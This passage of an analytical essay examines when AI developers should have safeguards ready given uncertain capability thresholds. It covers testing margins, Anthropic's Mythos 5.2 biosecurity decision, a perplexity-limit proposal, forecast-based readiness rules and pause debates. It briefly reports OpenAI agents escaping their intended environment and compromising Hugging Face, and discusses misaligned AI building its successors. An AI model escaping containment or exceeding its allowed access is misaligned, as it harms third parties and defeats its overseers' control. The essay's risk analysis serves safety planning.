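The first column uses Cotra's growth rates from 2020. The last column uses Anthropic's definition of doubled progress as two years' worth of progress in one year, so 10.7-fold growth becomes 10.7 × 10.7. If AI speeds up its own development that much, a company with a margin of 32 would have to install its safeguards immediately. At 10.7-fold growth, testing every three months reduces the full margin only from 32 to 18.

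Six months of growth at the 10.7-fold rate would reduce Anthropic's original sixfold buffer to a factor of 1.8. That is about three more months of growth, which would have to cover both the installation and anything the tests had missed.

A company that stops development while it installs safeguards doesn't need the last row of the table. Anthropic's early commitment to pause therefore reduced the margin it needed. Now that the commitment depends on what competitors do, Anthropic needs either a larger margin or safeguards that are ready sooner.

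The formula gives the required ratio of D to W, but the company has to choose W without knowing D. Suppose its prior for D is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. To be 95% sure of a margin of 32, it must set the alarm about 1,400 times below its median estimate of the dangerous level. That is three years of growth at the 10.7-fold rate. Most of this distance comes from uncertainty about D, so testing more often would hardly shorten it.

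### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold covers AI that helps people with basic technical training make known types of weapon. The higher one covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists, from designing the weapon to using it.

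Anthropic can't test this directly, so it gave people substitute problems and had graders score the reports they wrote with the model's help. One problem concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to passages of Anthropic's report quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 people who worked on bacteriophages said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report, with this model or an earlier one, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered.

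Mowshowitz agreed with the decision because the improvement was modest and probably hadn't taken the model past the threshold, but he wanted to know what result would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. The estimate of time saved grew by a factor of 1.8 from one model to the next. A forecaster could extend that trend but couldn't get a date from it, because Anthropic hasn't said how many days saved would mark the threshold. Nobody knows whether the danger begins at a feasibility score of 4 or 9 out of 10 either, so a score of 3 doesn't show how far the model is from it.

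He also doubted that these tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. The models fail in particular ways, and someone may eventually find a way around those failures. The margin formula assumes that capability grows steadily between tests. If removing one weakness increases capability by more than the margin, a model can go from below the alarm level to above the danger level without scoring in between. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar limitation of its assessment of misaligned AI, the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale.

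In the biology exercise, the teams reported serious practical problems, some of which came from the products and tools around the model. Better tools could therefore raise the scores of a model that Anthropic has already tested and released.

Existing safeguards reduce the harm if a model crosses the threshold unnoticed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the general public gets Fable, which is the same model with strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If a model crosses the higher threshold, Anthropic plans mainly to apply its existing protections to more kinds of use, which should be fairly quick. For the industry as a whole it recommends much more, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced groups from stealing the model. That would take longer to install, so it would need a larger margin.

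These decisions are getting harder as models improve. A company justifies a release partly by pointing to things the model can't do, and a LessWrong writer argues in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* that few tests can still show such limits. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it could no longer easily rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

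Anthropic has since declared that threshold met based on a forecast. Its policy covers a doubling of the pace of progress that the company either observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the decision in a stock-market filing on 10 November, citing what it expected from future models. The company had stated a day earlier that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, a judgement that Mowshowitz disputed. Acting on a forecast gives a company more time than waiting for a test result, but it makes the decision depend on the forecast's accuracy.

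### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward eight days earlier. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman named no outside body to check compliance.

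Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, then

loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2. At a perplexity of 2, a model is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

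A forecaster can put these numbers into the formula for a crossing date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's range takes about five or six months at the faster rate and roughly three years at the slower rate.

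OpenAI can measure its present level on this scale very precisely, but the loss doesn't measure harm. To learn the loss at which a danger appears, somebody has to find out what models at each loss can do. OpenAI learned that new mathematics came at a loss of about 0.76 because a model reached that loss and produced some. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast about capabilities in general rather than any particular danger. He concedes that perplexity is detached from tests a company could act on and that its floor is unknown. The loss can't fall to zero, because some text is unpredictable for any model.

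A given loss doesn't correspond to a fixed level of capability either. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in his reply of 4 December (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026) that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists his figures for several OpenAI models alongside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

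| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below o1 and o3. As reinforcement learning improves, models can reach a dangerous capability at a higher loss than before, so a loss limit that was strict enough when companies agreed on it may later be too permissive.

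Kaplan warns that a limit would also lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Ivanov finds in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among reasoning models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best ones (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of about 1.9 between six-monthly tests, instead of 3.3.

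Kaplan's other main objection is that companies can manipulate the number, for example through the way they set up training or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme case. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite even if it is extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Each company also measures the loss on its own code, so Kaplan says outsiders can compare only how fast the losses fall. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test data.

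They support a limit on perplexity anyway, preferably as one measure among several. They think not knowing where the danger begins makes it harder to decide when to impose a limit, but they would impose one now because they consider today's alignment, security and social preparation inadequate. That argument doesn't depend on locating the threshold, but a company that wants to keep developing until just before the danger begins has to know where it is, and measuring perplexity more precisely won't reveal that.

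## When safeguards must be ready if the threshold is uncertain

A company that doesn't know what level of capability is dangerous can still choose a date by which its safeguards should be ready. The right date depends on the company's forecast of when AI will reach that level and on how much worse it is to be late than early.

Suppose the safeguards are ready at date r and AI crosses the threshold at date T. If r comes after T, each year of lateness costs c_l, in harm or the risk of it. If r comes before T, each year of earliness costs c_e, because the company is paying for protection that nobody needs yet. Now consider postponing r by a day. If AI has already crossed, the company pays for one more day at the rate c_l. If not, it saves a day at the rate c_e. Write F(r) for the probability that AI crosses by date r. The best date is the one at which the expected cost of a further day's delay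 equals the expected saving:

c_l × F(r) = c_e × (1 − F(r)), so F(r) = c_e / (c_e + c_l)

If each year that safeguards are late is nine times as bad as each year they are early, the company should have them ready by the 10th percentile of its distribution for the crossing date, which is the date by which it thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will have crossed the threshold. Shops use the same kind of calculation to decide how much perishable stock to order.

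Under this rule, more uncertainty usually means an earlier date. For a bell curve with median m and standard deviation σ, the best date is m + zσ, where z is negative for any percentile below the 50th. For the forecaster in the earlier example, whose median crossing date was eight years away, the table shows how many years from now her safeguards should be ready.

| Cost of a late year relative to an early one | Standard deviation of 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
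|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times | 5.4 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Three times | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| The same | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| One third | 9.3 | 10.7 | 12.0 |

If having safeguards ready a year early is as bad as having them ready a year late, a planner should aim for the median crossing date, however uncertain she is. If a year early is worse, more uncertainty around the same median makes the best date later. The effect also depends on which side of the distribution widens, because the best date is set only by the total probability of a crossing before and after it. Stretching the late tail by a century therefore doesn't change that date.

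If the forecast has a standard deviation of four years and being late is nine times as bad as being early, the best plan has an expected loss equal to 7.0 years of early readiness. The expected loss is 8.3 for being ready today and 16.0 for aiming for the median. A company that doesn't fully trust its forecast therefore loses little by being too early, provided that being late is several times as bad.

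Some harms happen once, at the first unprotected crossing, rather than building up each year. If that harm is K and each year of early readiness costs c_e, the company should be ready when the hazard rate reaches c_e/K. The hazard rate is the chance per year of crossing the threshold, given that it hasn't been crossed yet. If the harm equals the cost of 20 years of early readiness, safeguards should be ready when the hazard rate reaches 5% a year, which happens at about year 3 in the forecaster's estimate. If it equals the cost of 100 years, the company should be ready now, because today's hazard rate of 1.4% is already above 1%.

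### Applying the rule to the August 2026 forecasts

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each published a distribution for the arrival of the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

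Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are 26 months apart, but their 10th percentiles differ by only five months. Halstead's median is 14 months later than Kokotajlo's, but their 10th percentiles are the same. If all three thought being late was nine times as bad as being early, each would want safeguards ready by his 10th percentile, which falls in the first half of 2027. Their 90th percentiles, which span 40 years, don't affect these dates.

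When the forecasts appeared, the earliest of these deadlines was less than five months away and the latest was ten months away. A safeguard that takes a year to build would miss all of them. A company following the rule would have had to start immediately and prioritize protections it could install within months.

A deliberate slowdown would make the dates later, but the forecasts leave that out. The Automated Coder is a milestone in software work rather than a danger level, and some dangers may come sooner, as OpenAI's August warning about Astra's hacking ability suggests.

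### Work that pays off late

The chance that AI crosses the threshold late matters more for projects that take years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he thought it less likely than not.

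Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years from planning to having an effect. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. The same reasoning applies to doctorates, new organisations and new fields of research. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives early.

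A five-year project looks much less attractive under the August forecasts. If it began that month and were useful only if finished before the Automated Coder arrives, it would keep less than 10% of its value on Kokotajlo's distribution and about 40% on a smooth curve through Lifland's three percentiles. To be worth choosing over work that is useful immediately, the project would have to be more than ten times as valuable under Kokotajlo's forecast, about two and a half times as valuable under Lifland's, and 1.25 times as valuable under Ord's, which is for a later milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland could therefore agree on when safeguards must be ready but disagree on whether a student should start a doctorate.

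Ord also points out that if AI arrives late, the world will be different by then. By 2035, other companies may lead the field, other politicians will hold office, and the technology may have changed as much as it has since the time before language models. A long project should therefore depend as little as possible on present circumstances.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should still focus on early arrival. Fewer people are working on the problem now, the near future is easier to plan for, and early arrival is more dangerous, so effort spent preparing for it achieves more. Work aimed at early dates also tends to stay useful if AI comes late, while long projects often don't help if it comes early. If so, people should put more effort into preparing for early dates than the probabilities alone would justify.

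Ord agrees that governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may focus on it too much. Another commenter disagrees, because much of the field's research concerns problems that would take years to solve, and hardly any explains what to do if there is less time. Neither has figures for how people in the field divide their effort, and Ord acknowledges that this is hard to know.

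### Moving towards a threshold nobody can see

The readiness rule treats the crossing date as fixed, but AI companies control how fast they approach the threshold. Climate economists have studied a similar problem, in which nobody knows how much warming would set off an irreversible change such as the melting of Greenland's ice sheet.

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) simulates a policymaker who learns about the threshold's location by observing the climate's response in each period. The possibility of tipping raised the best carbon tax, by an amount that grew over time, and lowered peak warming by up to 0.5°C. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) models several thresholds that affect one another. Including them nearly doubled today's best tax and raised the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150%.

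If a crossing is immediately apparent, a planner who has seen no harm knows that every level so far was safe. The next step can still be more dangerous than the last. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the next eight orders of magnitude of effective compute. The first order of magnitude has a 12.5% chance of crossing it. If AI passes four safely, the fifth has a 25% chance, because the threshold must be in the remaining four. The planner should continue only while the benefit of another step exceeds the chance of crossing multiplied by the damage. Once she stops, she has no reason to go back, and she learns nothing more about where the threshold is. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* describes the same pattern in natural resource management, where a decision-maker learns nothing new about the tipping point until reserves fall to a new low.

 

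That 2025 paper also lets reserves vary at random, so they can reach a new low without anyone choosing it. An AI company faces the same risk when it trains a more capable model than it expected.

In the example, going up four orders of magnitude carries a 50% chance of crossing the threshold, whether the company does it in one step or forty. Smaller steps help if the company notices a crossing before it takes the next step and can then undo it or limit the harm. With forty steps, it would overshoot the threshold by at most a factor of 1.26, compared with up to 10,000 with one step. If it can't detect the crossing or can't respond effectively, smaller steps only delay the harm, which is useful only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

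Real incidents can meet these conditions in part. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI could stop further development but couldn't undo the break-in.

A crossing may also go unnoticed for years. In the model in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026), a catastrophe happens some time after the step that sets it off, and the planner can't see in the meantime that it has been set off. The paper uses the term "legacy of the past" for the probability that an earlier step has already set off a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

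Suppose a company has just raised effective compute by two orders of magnitude, and there was a 14% chance that the threshold lay in that range, as on the forecaster's bell curve. Suppose also that harm follows a crossing after a random delay averaging two years, with a constant chance per year. After t years without harm or further progress,

legacy = 0.14e^(−t/2) / (0.86 + 0.14e^(−t/2))

The legacy falls from 14% to 9% after one year and to 6% after two. But at the growth rate in Epoch AI's data, a company that kept going would add another order of magnitude in the first year, with an 18% chance of crossing the threshold on the same bell curve. New risk would build up faster than the old risk faded. So the size of a step is how far AI advances before the results of the last step are in. A pause allows time for those results to arrive, but the company still wouldn't know how much further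 it could safely go.

In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner with a high legacy should retreat if doing so would reduce the damage, wait, and resume once the danger has faded. Otherwise, a high legacy is a reason to go further and enjoy the benefits while they last. In one of their pandemic simulations, which gives economic output a high priority, the planner stops at an infection level of 50 if she is sure that no catastrophe is under way, but aims for 110 if she is sure that one is.

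For AI, the case for retreat is strongest when the company still controls the model and can withdraw it. Withdrawing the model does little about stolen weights or a published method. These climate and pandemic models also have a single planner, whereas an AI company that retreats alone leaves its competitors free to continue.

### Preparing, pausing or waiting for a demonstration

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind want an "anytime" approach to safety, in which developers can put protections in place quickly if needed. They think it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they concentrate on methods that fit current ways of training models. As a result, they give less attention to methods that might offer stronger guarantees but might not be ready in time.

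The readiness rule supports this approach when preparing a safeguard is much less burdensome than using it. Preparation takes money and staff time, while use may also make a model less helpful or delay its release. If preparing a year early is 1/99 as bad as preparing a year late, the company should finish preparing by the first percentile of its distribution. It can leave the safeguard off until a later percentile, or until a test result justifies turning it on.

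Shah and colleagues also assume that AI's general capabilities won't jump sharply while computation and research effort grow gradually. Developers can then find flaws step by step and plan only for the next few increases in scale. The assumption is about progress per unit of computation and research effort, not per year. If AI speeds up research, developers may have very little time to notice a problem, and the researchers expect to hand more of the safety work to AI.

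Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures mainly on capabilities that AI has demonstrated. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. But they would also prepare for the earlier plausible dates, because they think being caught unprepared is much worse than building testing facilities too soon. They would use job losses and wage changes to decide when to start helping workers, though governments would need years to set up the programmes.

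Sarma and colleagues propose several signals for rethinking plans, including AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. If METR's 50% time horizon keeps doubling at its latest rate, it would reach two weeks in early 2027 and four weeks by that summer. Planners who wait for that signal may therefore have only months to respond. Sarma and colleagues accept that on the shortest timelines there may be no time to watch the evidence and adjust.

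In November, Lifland and colleagues called for companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development if a Superhuman AI Researcher is due in 2027. They would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on course to align such a system (make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend), and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also think China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself.

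A pause delays the crossing instead of making safeguards ready sooner, so it can help when they can't be ready in time. It also sacrifices far more than preparation does. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Enough about AI timelines*, recommends a pause partly because the proposal doesn't depend on knowing when powerful AI will arrive. The benefits lost still depend on that date, though. A pause that begins ten years before the danger, and lasts until the danger has passed, gives up ten years of benefits.

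Governments and companies could apply the anytime approach to a pause by preparing for one without starting it. Nolan (2026) reports that more than 1,200 AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked the US government in July to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it becomes necessary. Pachocki of OpenAI went further, writing in a blog post quoted by Axios that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

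### How far to trust the early tail

This argument assumes that acting too late is worse than acting too early. Sarma and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this is always true. Money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones, restrict openly shared models and block defensive uses of AI. They can also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. These drawbacks are easy to overlook next to a vivid catastrophe, and a planner can justify almost any precaution by invoking a large enough one.

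These objections apply more to restrictions than to preparation. A company or government that estimates c_e separately for each measure will get different values, and so different dates. Testing facilities and technical staff are useful no matter when AI arrives, so little is lost by starting early. A ban on a type of model causes large losses each year, so imposing it early is justified only if acting late would do much more harm or if there is better evidence that the danger is near.

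People who warn early can also lose credibility. Ord expects this to happen with *AI 2027* if 2027 passes without the events in its scenario, because many readers took the scenario as a firm prediction rather than an illustration. He suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

A more technical objection is that a wide distribution may reflect poor modelling. The 10th percentile is then a weak basis for a plan, because forecasters usually examine that part of the distribution least. The deadline for safeguards will be too early if a forecaster widens her distribution just to seem modest, and too late if she leaves out an important source of doubt.

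Past forecasts suggest that the second error can be serious. Someone who prepared for 2031, the 10th percentile of Cotra's 2020 forecast, would be much better placed now than someone who prepared for her median of about 2050. In November, Lifland thought a harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027, which was much closer to his August 10th percentile than to his August median. AI has reached neither milestone, so these cases don't prove that early percentiles are accurate, but in both the early percentile gave some protection against errors in the rest of the forecast.

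Waiting makes sense if the planner will learn something in time to change the decision, but people often treat uncertainty itself as a reason to wait, or as permission to plan for whichever date suits them. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before, because experts also consider it credible that it won't. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the trade-off between waiting and acting early in climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when they learn slowly and could reach a tipping point soon. The paper reports that for realistic climate models, the risk of irreversible change usually outweighs the value of waiting.

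AI seems closer to the case where acting early is better, because it is advancing quickly and forecasters still disagree widely about thresholds. Better uplift studies could reduce uncertainty about AI's current capabilities within months, and a company might reasonably delay an expensive restriction for that long. It would have much less reason to delay cheap preparation, or to expect to learn where the threshold is by waiting a year.
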